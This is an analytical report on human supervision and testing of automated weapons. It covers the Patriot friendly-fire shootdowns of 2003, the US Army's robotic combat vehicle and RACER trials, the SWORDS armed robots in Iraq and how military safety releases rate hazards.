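The Tornado was flying home at the speed and height set by the published procedures. It carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which marks an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio query. Ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, but it did not work in flight, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

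The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" refers to this isolation from other units, not to who chose the target.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew's display showed the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. The Tornado did not answer an encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The battery could not send the simpler, unencrypted query because it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although the Tornado's transponder would not have answered that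 query either if it had no power.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained. The British inquiry called them fully trained, but found that their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms and the weapons Iraq actually had.

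American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That is more worrying than negligence, because another crew following the same procedures would probably have fired too. British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

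### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when several nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. A second battery and the command centre made the same mistake, according to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the matching reports made everyone more confident. But if the radars were interfering with one another, their agreement was poor evidence that the missile was real.

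Accounts differ on what happened next. In the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's seeker to find, so it homed on White's jet. Hawley's account is probably more reliable, because his team had studied the inquiry documents and his version explains more. If it is right, the new safeguard failed because, in automatic mode, the order to prepare a launcher also allowed it to fire.

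### The causes

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its classified report on Patriot's performance in the war. The summary, the British inquiry and Hawley's work together point to four main causes.

The Patriot computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were broad enough that the computer could misclassify a descending jet as one. The British inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. An order never to shoot at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because both appeared to the crews as missiles.

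The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly across the force. The Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had revealed the same problem, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships could not reliably share and match their tracks. A battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own headquarters.

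*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Operators with this bias stop checking the machine and do what it recommends. The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment, so crews had learned a routine that worked only when the computer was right.

Such a routine might suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. American Patriots made 11 engagements in all, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. That is only one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 sorties or so. When real targets are rare, a tiny error rate can account for a large share of the shots, as with the loitering munition in a district full of trucks.

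### What the tests had shown

Ordinary test flights would have been unlikely to reveal an error this rare. At a rate of one in 20,000 flights, the Army would have needed about 61,000 test flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But testers can create the dangerous conditions on purpose, and they had done so several times.

UPI describes a 1988 exercise in which the military jammed radio and identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired" on them half the time. With IFF restored, the figure fell to 6 per cent. A 1993 test in crowded airspace again produced simulated friendly fire, at a rate the National Research Council called unacceptably high.

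In a 1995 simulation, friendly fire fell by 86 per cent when crews waited 60 seconds before firing, and no additional hostile aircraft got through. The delay worked because friendly aircraft left their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. Waiting would have been hard in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew believed that a missile would reach them in about a minute.

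According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot's automatic logic confused one kind of target with another, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crew training did not include the warning. Ding, citing the military analyst Paul Scharre, adds that testers had identified the specific risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, as it did with the Tornado. By contrast, when a 1999 test showed the radar failing 2.4 times as often as expected, the programme brought that problem under control in later testing. One possible reason is that the radar could be judged against an expected failure rate, while the published inquiries mention no comparable limit on mistaken engagements.

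Planners could have caught the Tornado problem before the war by running the published return procedure, which the aircraft was following, through Patriot's classification rules on a computer. The false tracks near Karbala were harder to foresee because they arose from several radars working together. Tests of a single battery would have missed them, and Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to discover them.

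The biggest gap concerned the crews. Hawley found that designers and testers had paid little attention to which tasks the automation left to people, whether people could do them, and how reliably crew and machine would make decisions together. Ding blames this on users evaluating the system near the end of development, when a redesign would cost too much. In an earlier round of Patriot development, auditors had found that the Army was going ahead with production even though tests had shown major problems.

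Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls an investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but the test results support it.

### Measuring supervision

Patriot had several stop commands. UPI lists one that ceased fire, another that blocked automatic launches and a third that could destroy a missile already in flight. None of the inquiries attributes the shootdowns to a broken control. An inspector can confirm in minutes that such a control exists and works, but testers can measure whether a crew will use it in time, and on the right track, only by running trials with crews.

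Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, draw the same distinction. They say that supervision has to be "actual and not theoretical or abstract", and that a decision to fire counts as human control only if it comes from conscious reasoning. They also describe a problem with the supervisor's job, which is that designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to notice when the machine is wrong.

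A useful test would count both the friendly aircraft that the crew fires on and the real missiles that it lets through. It would also need a realistic time limit, and some runs with the IFF broken and the links to headquarters down.

Vigilance is harder to test. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew in a test knows that something will happen. Ding recounts that in trials of the Navy's Aegis air-defence system in the 1980s, auditors found that crews could work out roughly when a threat would come and from where. A realistic trial might give each of 60 crews a single false track at some point in 24 hours, which would take 1,440 hours of crew time to produce 60 results. Testers could save time by showing each crew a false track every hour, but those crews would soon learn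 to distrust the machine. Testers would then learn little from the scores about how a crew would perform after watching the machine work perfectly for months.

In September 2026, witnesses raised the same problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, Military Times reported. Her concerns included AI that recommends targets to a person who may lack the time, information or ability to challenge it. She wanted tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure and whether its decisions can be traced. The Tornado case supports her testimony, which was an argument rather than a measurement. The crew approved that shot with one minute to decide and little information beyond the machine's own classification.

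Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in input can make statistical AI produce very different outputs, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why. Patriot used explicit rules, so the British inquiry could establish why the Tornado had matched them, but an inquiry into a similar accident with a learned model might be unable to explain the model's output.

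### The case for the automatic mode

Patriot did well against missiles in 2003. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles calls for a high level of automation, because operators who had to approve every step could be overwhelmed.

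The war also showed a risk of tighter control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Some recent military writing favours more delegation to machines. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) treats protection as one of three missions for lethal autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual idea of human control assumes people micromanaging machines of limited ability. They propose a model closer to how commanders give subordinates a goal and limits. The Tornado case partly supports them. Narrower classification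 rules and safer return routes, both set by people in advance, might have saved the aircraft without requiring more of the Patriot crew in that one minute.

The need for speed against a missile salvo does not justify using the same settings when many friendly aircraft are flying. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, so commanders had few ways to keep the speed and add a check where they needed one.

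### What the Army changed

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents automatic launches and requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It replaced the awkward practice of keeping launchers on standby, according to Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe should prevent a repeat of the misunderstood order near Karbala. But a crew that believed the symbol on its screen, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, could still approve the launch.

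The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot, and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the computer's classifications. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

Training and careers changed less. Hawley's team showed units a training method built on repeated practice with difficult cases. Units were later able to buy the equipment for it, but the Army did little to adopt the method. By 2017, Hawley was reporting that training was not substantially longer and operators still moved on before becoming proficient.

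Later tests treated the crew as part of the problem. After one test, the Pentagon's test director, J. Michael Gilmore, warned that Patriot now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews in operational tests of later software still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

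## The US Army's ground robots: testing soldiers and machines together

The US Army put ordinary soldiers into trials of its armed ground robots years before it had chosen a vehicle, whereas Patriot's designers paid little attention to its crews until late in development. The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) programme began in 2019 with plans for light, medium and heavy versions. The robots would scout ahead of crewed armoured vehicles and guard their flanks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). Operators would ride in a crewed vehicle behind the robots, and the Army hoped that better software would eventually let one person control several of them.

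### Fort Carson, 2020

In the summer of 2020 a platoon from the 4th Infantry Division spent about a month at Fort Carson, Colorado, with four robots and two control vehicles. The robots, stand-ins for a future design, were old M113 tracked personnel carriers that engineers had fitted with cameras, remote controls and a 7.62 mm machine gun. The control vehicles were modified Bradleys with touchscreens, all-round cameras and a 25 mm gun, and each carried six soldiers. Four soldiers trained to operate the Bradleys and eight to drive the robots and fire their guns (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*). Each robot therefore took two people, or three counting the control vehicle's crew.

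Soldiers could control the robots from up to 2,000 metres away, but struggled to keep that distance in dense forest, Aerotech News reported. If the radio range is shorter in woodland, the Bradley has to follow more closely, and the people inside lose some of the protection the robot was meant to provide.

The soldiers and engineers also reported trouble with driving. The sensors could not tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep, and the robots could not detect soft sand and change gear as a driver would. Sergeant Matthew Morris wanted a better view down steep slopes to keep the vehicle from overturning. Another operator, Sergeant Scott Conklin, thought two people could handle the workload but that the frenetic pace of working with all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate. Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who led the Army's combat vehicle modernisation, called the robots'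 ability to spot enemy positions "exceptional", though Aerotech News gives no detection rate.

The gunnery results were better than these complaints might suggest. Evaluators scored four robot crews on a live-fire course under the Army's standards for crewed vehicles, which require at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement. The crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Three crews qualified in 20 of their combined 21, while the least experienced crew qualified in three of seven because it was slow to find and hit its targets. Six of the seven engagements on the course were defensive, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the crews would shoot during an attack.

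The same soldiers had little confidence in the machines. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robots' operators gave them an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability. Gunners gave higher ratings, but their averages were also below the neutral score of 4. Even after substantial training, soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, partly because the robots had technical faults and a speed limit in autonomous mode. The gunnery scores therefore largely measured how well people could drive and shoot by remote control, and provided much less evidence about the autonomy.

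The Army planned a second phase at Fort Hood, Texas, in late 2021, with three platoons, a longer-range radio link, a drone and software for recognising targets. It would then decide whether to continue testing, but the published plan included no result that the robots had to achieve. The Army could have drawn such requirements from the first phase, after which, according to MilitarySpot, it concluded that robots could extend a unit's reach once three technologies matured: the control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement. For the control link, for example, it might have required crews to keep control at 2,000 metres through forest in nine runs out of ten.

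### From more trials to cancellation

By 2024 the Army had gone ahead, and four companies held prototype contracts. But the number of soldiers per robot was not falling. After tests early that year at Fort Irwin, California, Army leaders believed that one control vehicle with five soldiers could handle two robots. In July a cavalry unit tried to run four robots from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024). If the extra vehicle also carried five soldiers, the ratio rose from 2.5 soldiers per robot to 3.75, which was worse than at Fort Carson. The Army did not expect early versions to have much autonomy, so soldiers would still have to drive them remotely from nearby.

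A company's demonstration with its own engineers at the controls could easily have missed this useful result. The programme continued, and the Army picked Textron's Ripsaw M3 as the winner, according to *Is the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle Program Dead?* In May 2025, it cancelled development. Two senior defence officials confirmed the decision in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*, along with the end of work on a helicopter engine and a reconnaissance drone.

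The Army probably stopped the programme because of cost and strategy. In *Letter to the Force*, Driscoll and George (2025) launched a wider overhaul of the Army that month, arguing that autonomous systems were becoming more lethal and less expensive. *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, a page by the conference organiser IDGA, attributes the change to complexity and rising costs. By August the Army had restarted the effort as the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, with a price cap of $650,000 per vehicle. It probably would not have done so within three months if its trials had convinced it that the idea was hopeless.

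The trials may still have contributed indirectly. A robot that needs almost four soldiers and most of an armoured vehicle to run it costs far more than its purchase price, and the new cap does not cover those operating costs.

### How to measure a human-machine team

The Army's trials show why a single score is not enough to judge how soldiers and robots perform together. The Fort Carson crews shot well with machines they distrusted. A team can also finish its task only because its operators are working at a pace they could not sustain for a second day.

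The most important measure is still task success. For a scouting team, testers might record how many of ten hidden vehicles it finds, how long it takes, how many robots it loses and how often it reports something that is not there. They also need a comparison, ideally a similar platoon doing the same job without robots, to tell whether the robots helped or the soldiers were just good scouts.

Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire. In the best-known one, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The index is quick and inexpensive, but it records only how busy people felt. An operator who has stopped checking one of the robots may feel unhurried and report a low workload. Testers can guard against this by adding a small second task, such as answering radio calls, and timing the replies. Slow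 replies suggest that the operator has little attention to spare.

The setting can affect the ratings too. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found no significant overall difference in workload between people working with robots in virtual and real environments. By the last trial, however, the real-world group reported a higher workload (0.70 against 0.58). That gap was barely statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that simulations understate workload. The experiment also found no significant link between performance and either trust or workload in either setting, so at least in that task, questionnaires could not have replaced measuring performance.

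Takeover time is how long an operator needs to regain effective control after a robot gets into difficulty. Testers should start timing when the problem begins, because noticing it may take longer than grabbing the controls. In a trial that DARPA (2023) described, a fleet of robotic vehicles covered 246 miles of rough ground in 24.6 hours of driving, an average of 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a vehicle travels about 36 metres in eight seconds, far enough to reach a ditch. Testers should therefore report the slowest takeovers as well as the average.

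Trust is useful only if it matches what the machine can do. Suppose a robot flags 100 objects as enemy vehicles and is wrong about ten of them. An operator who trusts it completely and accepts all 100 catches none of the errors, as happened with the false missile track in Kuwait. An operator who rejects 50 at random catches about five errors but also discards about 45 correct detections. Testers can count both kinds of mistake to see whether operators doubt the machine when it is wrong. By this standard, the low ratings at Fort Carson were not necessarily a failure of the soldiers, because the robots had real faults and a crew that trusted them more might have let one go into a pond.

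Crew members' ratings are not independent of each other. Gunners at Fort Carson considered the self-driving software a problem even though they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators had influenced the gunners.

Researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many robots one person can operate. If a robot can work unattended for a time T and then needs a person's attention for a time I, one person can look after at most T/I + 1 robots. For example, if each robot drives itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one person can operate at most four. If the soldier has to steer all the time, T is zero and the limit is one. The Army's early robots needed more than one soldier each, because each needed a gunner as well as a driver. The formula is optimistic, since it assumes that robots never need help at the same time and that a person can switch between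 them instantly.

Units have used more robots per soldier when the robots were smaller. A squad-sized unit of the 1st Cavalry Division operated ten FireAnts, four-wheeled robots weighing about 27 kg, according to El Español's *EEUU ensaya el blindado del futuro* (2026). An American infantry squad has nine soldiers, so this was roughly one robot each. But a squad may be able to switch on and direct more robots than it can supervise well in a fight, and the article gives no scores for the mission.

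### The Army Research Laboratory's 13 soldiers

In October 2018, the Army Research Laboratory observed one Army crew and one Marine crew during a week of live-fire gunnery with crewed and robotic vehicles. In its study of 30 September 2026, the laboratory examined a more complicated team, but in a simulator.

Military Times reports that 13 soldiers operated a mixed air and ground formation during a two-week simulation. The formation included a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft of the type the Army wants as a replacement for its current helicopters, and a shared supply of "launched effects", which are small drones released from aircraft or vehicles. People controlled the opposing force, which tried to interfere with the formation's operations. The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating, and their reported workload stayed stable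 as the missions became more complex. The results suggest that, under the conditions tested, soldiers can work with robots in this way without an unsustainable mental burden.

The human opponents strengthen the design because people look for weaknesses that a scripted enemy would ignore. Two weeks is long enough for a team to get past its first confusion with the controls, and 13 people are enough to reveal common problems. If a display confuses one soldier in five, a sample of 13 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one soldier it confuses.

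A test with 13 soldiers can easily miss rarer problems. If a fault affects one soldier in 20, the chance of seeing it among 13 is slightly less than half. Even if none of the 13 had been overloaded, the result would be consistent, at a 95 per cent confidence level, with overload in up to about a fifth of all soldiers. These figures also assume 13 independent cases, but the soldiers worked as one formation and could affect each other's performance and opinions, so in some respects the study had a sample of one team.

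The stable workload could also have more than one explanation. If the missions became harder over the days, the soldiers' growing experience could have hidden the added difficulty. Starting a fresh team on the hardest missions would help separate the two effects. The soldiers might also have kept their workload steady by neglecting some of the equipment. Mission scores would help rule that out, but Military Times does not report any.

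A simulator leaves out much of what went wrong at Fort Carson. It includes only the puddles and radio failures that its programmers modelled, and its crews are in no danger. The study is good evidence that the Army should try this formation outdoors, but it cannot establish how often the robots would get stuck or how a frightened crew would supervise them. Military Times notes that the study did not demonstrate autonomous manoeuvre by a brigade, and that another of the laboratory's studies listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as subjects needing more research.

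### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

The driving software has improved since 2020, largely because of a programme called RACER. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started it in 2021 to let vehicles cross rough country at the speed of a human driver, without GPS or detailed maps. Engineers can install the resulting software on any vehicle with suitable sensors.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes two trials with soldiers in late 2025. In October, engineers at Fort Hood used a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched line of explosives that clears a path through a minefield. In November, cavalry soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA wrote that the vehicles had navigated complex terrain without human intervention, but Davis (2025) called the vehicle semi-autonomous in an Army video caption, *RACER Autonomy Enhances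 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*. DARPA also reported that it could retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This would be valuable in a war, but testers would then have to check a model that was only a day old.

On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles operated together at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in front of about two dozen military and government visitors. The American command in Europe had asked for robots that could go beyond the front line, and Fort Knox stood in for European terrain. The fullest account is OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which retells an Army article.

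The demonstration used four vehicles, three of which carried drones. It began with a simulated warning based on satellite images. An operator assigned the mission, and the lead vehicle set off along a track while the others waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket struck a target about 275 metres away. The fourth vehicle then advanced as the leader crossed the top of the hill.

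The vehicles drove, searched and tracked by themselves, and sent the operator a cropped picture of each detection. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA adviser Jason Gregory: "They don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." A cropped picture is quick to check, but it may leave out an ambulance parked next to the target, and an operator who sees only what the robots flag won't know what they missed.

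Tom's Hardware also reported that testers considered the vehicles ready for deployment and for "a host of other missions", including delivering food and ammunition. OKDiario reported only that the Army had mentioned logistics as a possible use. Nobody had published hit rates, errors or response times.

| Task | What the event showed | What a claim of readiness would need |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Four vehicles moved along a track and over a hill without drivers | Many runs on unfamiliar ground, in mud, snow and darkness, with a count of human rescues |
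| Finding targets | The lead vehicle stopped at a possible target and sent a picture | Rates of missed targets and false alarms, with decoys and civilians present |
| Human approval | An operator approved one simulated shot | Decision times and errors for ordinary soldiers who receive several pictures at once |
| Firing | A simulated rocket reached its target | Live firing under a safety release, including trials in which the link or software fails |
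| Communications | Operators followed all four vehicles from a room | The same mission under jamming |
| Supply | No delivery in the published accounts | Repeated trips with full loads, and a plan for recovering broken-down vehicles |

After one successful supply run, the Army could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is at least 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that at least nine runs in ten succeed, it would need 29 runs without a failure.

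The claim is more plausible for supply than for combat. A supply robot mainly has to drive, and RACER had been through years of driving trials before Fort Knox. If a delivery fails, the soldiers can usually send another robot. There is much less public evidence that the system can search for targets, and Gregory described the event as the first time the team had gone from satellite images to the ground. Until then it had tested parts of the system at company sites. DARPA planned another test for December to collect soldiers' opinions. That is a sensible next step, but it means the remark about readiness came before the people who would use the vehicles had tried the full system.

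### The 2028 deadline

In a memorandum on 1 October 2026, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the service to speed up work on six kinds of autonomous capability so that they can be fielded by fiscal 2028, which ends in September of that year. The National Law Review lists them as autonomous fires, combat vehicles, resupply by watercraft, breaching systems, reconnaissance and target acquisition, and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems. The memorandum also set up a new command for autonomous systems. Neither The National Law Review nor Military Times reports any level of reliability or team performance that the systems must reach by the deadline.

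There is an argument for setting the date first. Two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, want brigades to train with large numbers of robots at their home bases before the technology is perfect, so that they can find failures and adjust their tactics. They also argue that a brigade cannot expand its use of robots if each one needs a soldier at the controls all the time. The 2024 trial supports them on both points, because the shortage of control vehicles appeared only when a real unit tried to use four robots. But they are arguing for training with unfinished machines, and their argument would justify sending those machines to war only if the training had gone well.

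Breaching may provide the first check. Engineers who clear a path through a minefield under fire have one of the most dangerous jobs in the Army, so even a mediocre robot could save lives. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields and other obstacles, with operators controlling them from beyond line of sight. It plans to assess the breaching unit in early 2027.

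Soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, have been experimenting with similar equipment. Biesecker's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan* describes an event in August that included a self-driving Ford pickup, drones with mine-detecting software and an automated shotgun turret for shooting down enemy drones. According to Military Times, the turret needed human authorisation to fire.

The reports on the breaching programme give no criteria for the 2027 assessment. The Army could, for example, require the unit to open a lane within a set time in 18 of 20 attempts, with the enemy jamming its radios, and have engineers check each lane afterwards for live mines. It could also limit how many soldiers come within range of enemy fire, since the purpose of the robots is to keep soldiers out of that range.

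## Armed ground robots in American service: SWORDS and CODiAQ

The US Army sent three SWORDS robots, small tracked machines armed with machine guns, to Iraq in 2007, 13 years before the Fort Carson trials. In 2026 CODiAQ, a four-legged robot with a grenade launcher or a shotgun, passed a safety check by the Army's test command and became eligible for trials with special operations troops. Safety approval of this kind concerns the danger a robot poses to the people around it, not its usefulness in combat, which the Army never determined for SWORDS.

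### Three robots in Iraq

SWORDS was a Talon, Foster-Miller's bomb-disposal robot, armed with an M249 light machine gun. A soldier used a terminal to drive the robot and aim the gun, which fired only when the soldier pressed a button, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*. In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 of the robots to Iraq that spring.

The robots did not deploy as planned. A year later they were still in field tests, according to DVIDS's *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*, an official military news report. Safety concerns delayed their deployment. Early machines sometimes spun out of control, and a weak radio signal could delay commands by seconds, according to lemonodor's *SWORDS* (2007), a blog post that quotes Wired magazine's Danger Room. Robots of this type can move at about six miles per hour, so one would travel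 another 13 metres if a stop command arrived five seconds late.

Engineers reworked the robot, and it gained a safety certification in 2006. Three robots reached Iraq in April 2007 with a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, and the Army formally approved them for combat in June, according to *Rifle toting robots go into battles in Iraq*. The Army had also approved 80 more under an urgent materiel release, which is faster than the usual release, but nobody ever built them. In *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready*, Ward (2007) quoted an Army spokesman who blamed limited funding for the delay.

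Accounts differ on what the three robots did in Iraq. In 2007 an officer mentioned reconnaissance and street patrols. The following year Robert Quinn, an executive at Foster-Miller, said they were stuck in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior Army leaders were uneasy about sending them on combat missions. He asked why, if the robot could not move, the Army did not "just put it on a tripod". In a statement reproduced in *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), the Army mentioned surveillance and guard duty and confirmed that nobody had used the gun in combat. The robots probably did few street patrols, if any.

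### The story of the runaway gun

SWORDS was still deployed in Iraq when Popular Mechanics reported in April 2008 that the Army had pulled it out almost immediately, after a gun moved without a command. The Register (2008) retold the report as a joke about a robot rebellion that had terrified the troops. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, confirmed by email that the robots were still deployed, according to Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). He also said that no gun had ever fired when it was not supposed to.

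Foster-Miller's spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, went further and called the whole story "an urban legend". That was too strong, because she herself listed three uncommanded movements, all before the 2006 certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, and the company responded with redundant wiring and double soldering. In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. When its motor began to overheat, the robot shut the motor off to protect it and slid downhill. The shutdown worked as designed, but the designers had apparently not considered its effect on a steep slope.

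It is less clear which movement made the Army lose trust in the robot. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that Fahey told a conference that the turret had moved by itself and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* described a demonstration for senior officers, shortly before the robots left for Iraq, at which the chassis moved. Sandbags would hold a chassis still but not a turret, which slightly favours the later version. If that demonstration took place after the 2006 certification, Black's list of three is incomplete.

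The effort ended for lack of confidence and money, and each problem made the other worse. Fahey blamed the urgent request behind SWORDS for speeding up development without thorough engineering. The Army's acquisition office did not ask for funds to buy the other 80 robots. Quinn complained that soldiers had too few robots to train with and so could not work out tactics for them, and the lack of tactics was itself a reason to keep the robots out of combat.

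Fahey had warned that one bad accident could delay armed ground robots by 10 to 20 years. SWORDS had no such accident, yet almost a decade later neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had an established programme to buy armed ground robots. MAARS, the successor to SWORDS, had a heavier machine gun and better safety features. It moved and fired as intended at a demonstration in 2010, but that did not lead to a programme either.

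Some officers thought the Army was right to stop, whatever the reason. Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, argued in 2010 that commanders should not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan. Soldiers there already found it extremely difficult to tell fighters from civilians, and the law also required them to spare enemies who were wounded or had surrendered. Double soldering does not help an operator make those distinctions through a robot's camera.

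### How a safety release works

The Army test command's evaluators prepare a safety release by identifying the hazards, checking by test or analysis that the controls on each hazard work, and determining how much risk remains (Sumpter, 2025, *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*).

The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks each hazard by the severity of the worst credible accident and by its probability. An accident that could kill someone is catastrophic. The standard combines the two rankings in this grid, which a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, reproduces:

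| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a fault like the one Fahey described, which makes the turret turn by itself, could also fire the gun. A friendly soldier could die, so the severity is catastrophic. The following figures for the probability are invented. The robot carries out 400 missions in its life, and the turret moves without a command in one mission in 100. When it does, a friendly soldier is in front of the muzzle one time in 50, and the fault also fires the gun one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of 0.008 that the robot shoots a friendly soldier at some point in its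 life. The standard's example scale calls anything between one in 1,000 and one in 100 "occasional", and an occasional hazard with catastrophic severity is a high risk.

Engineers might then add an arming switch that physically breaks the firing circuit until the operator is ready to shoot. If the switch cuts the chance of a stray shot from one in ten to one in 1,000, the lifetime probability falls to 0.00008, which is "remote", and the risk drops to serious. A rule that keeps everyone out of the gun's arc might reduce the chance that someone is in the way from one in 50 to one in 5,000. The lifetime probability would then be just under one in a million, which is "improbable", and the risk would be medium. The risk cannot go lower while the robot carries live ammunition, because a stray shot could still kill someone.

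The probability figures are the weak point. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the turret moves by itself in no more than one mission in 100, testers would need 299 missions without any such movement. When no such data exist, the standard allows evaluators to use verbal descriptions of probability instead, according to another NDIA presentation. A rating of "remote" may therefore be based on an engineer's opinion rather than test results.

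Loss of the radio link needs its own analysis. A robot can be designed to stop and disarm its gun when the link fails, but the machine on the 45-degree slope shows that switching off a motor does not always keep a robot still. Even if the robot stops safely in a street, anyone could take its machine gun. The link is often lost near buildings because concrete and steel weaken the signal so much that in 2010, according to Shay, operators in towns had to stay within a few dozen yards of their robots.

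Under long-standing Pentagon policy, the service's top acquisition official must then accept any high risk that remains, the executive in charge of a group of programmes any serious risk, and the programme manager anything lower. Since 2007 they have had to do this before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. The unit's commander makes a further decision, taking the safety release into account. The officers who put SWORDS behind sandbags used this discretion to be more cautious than the certification required.

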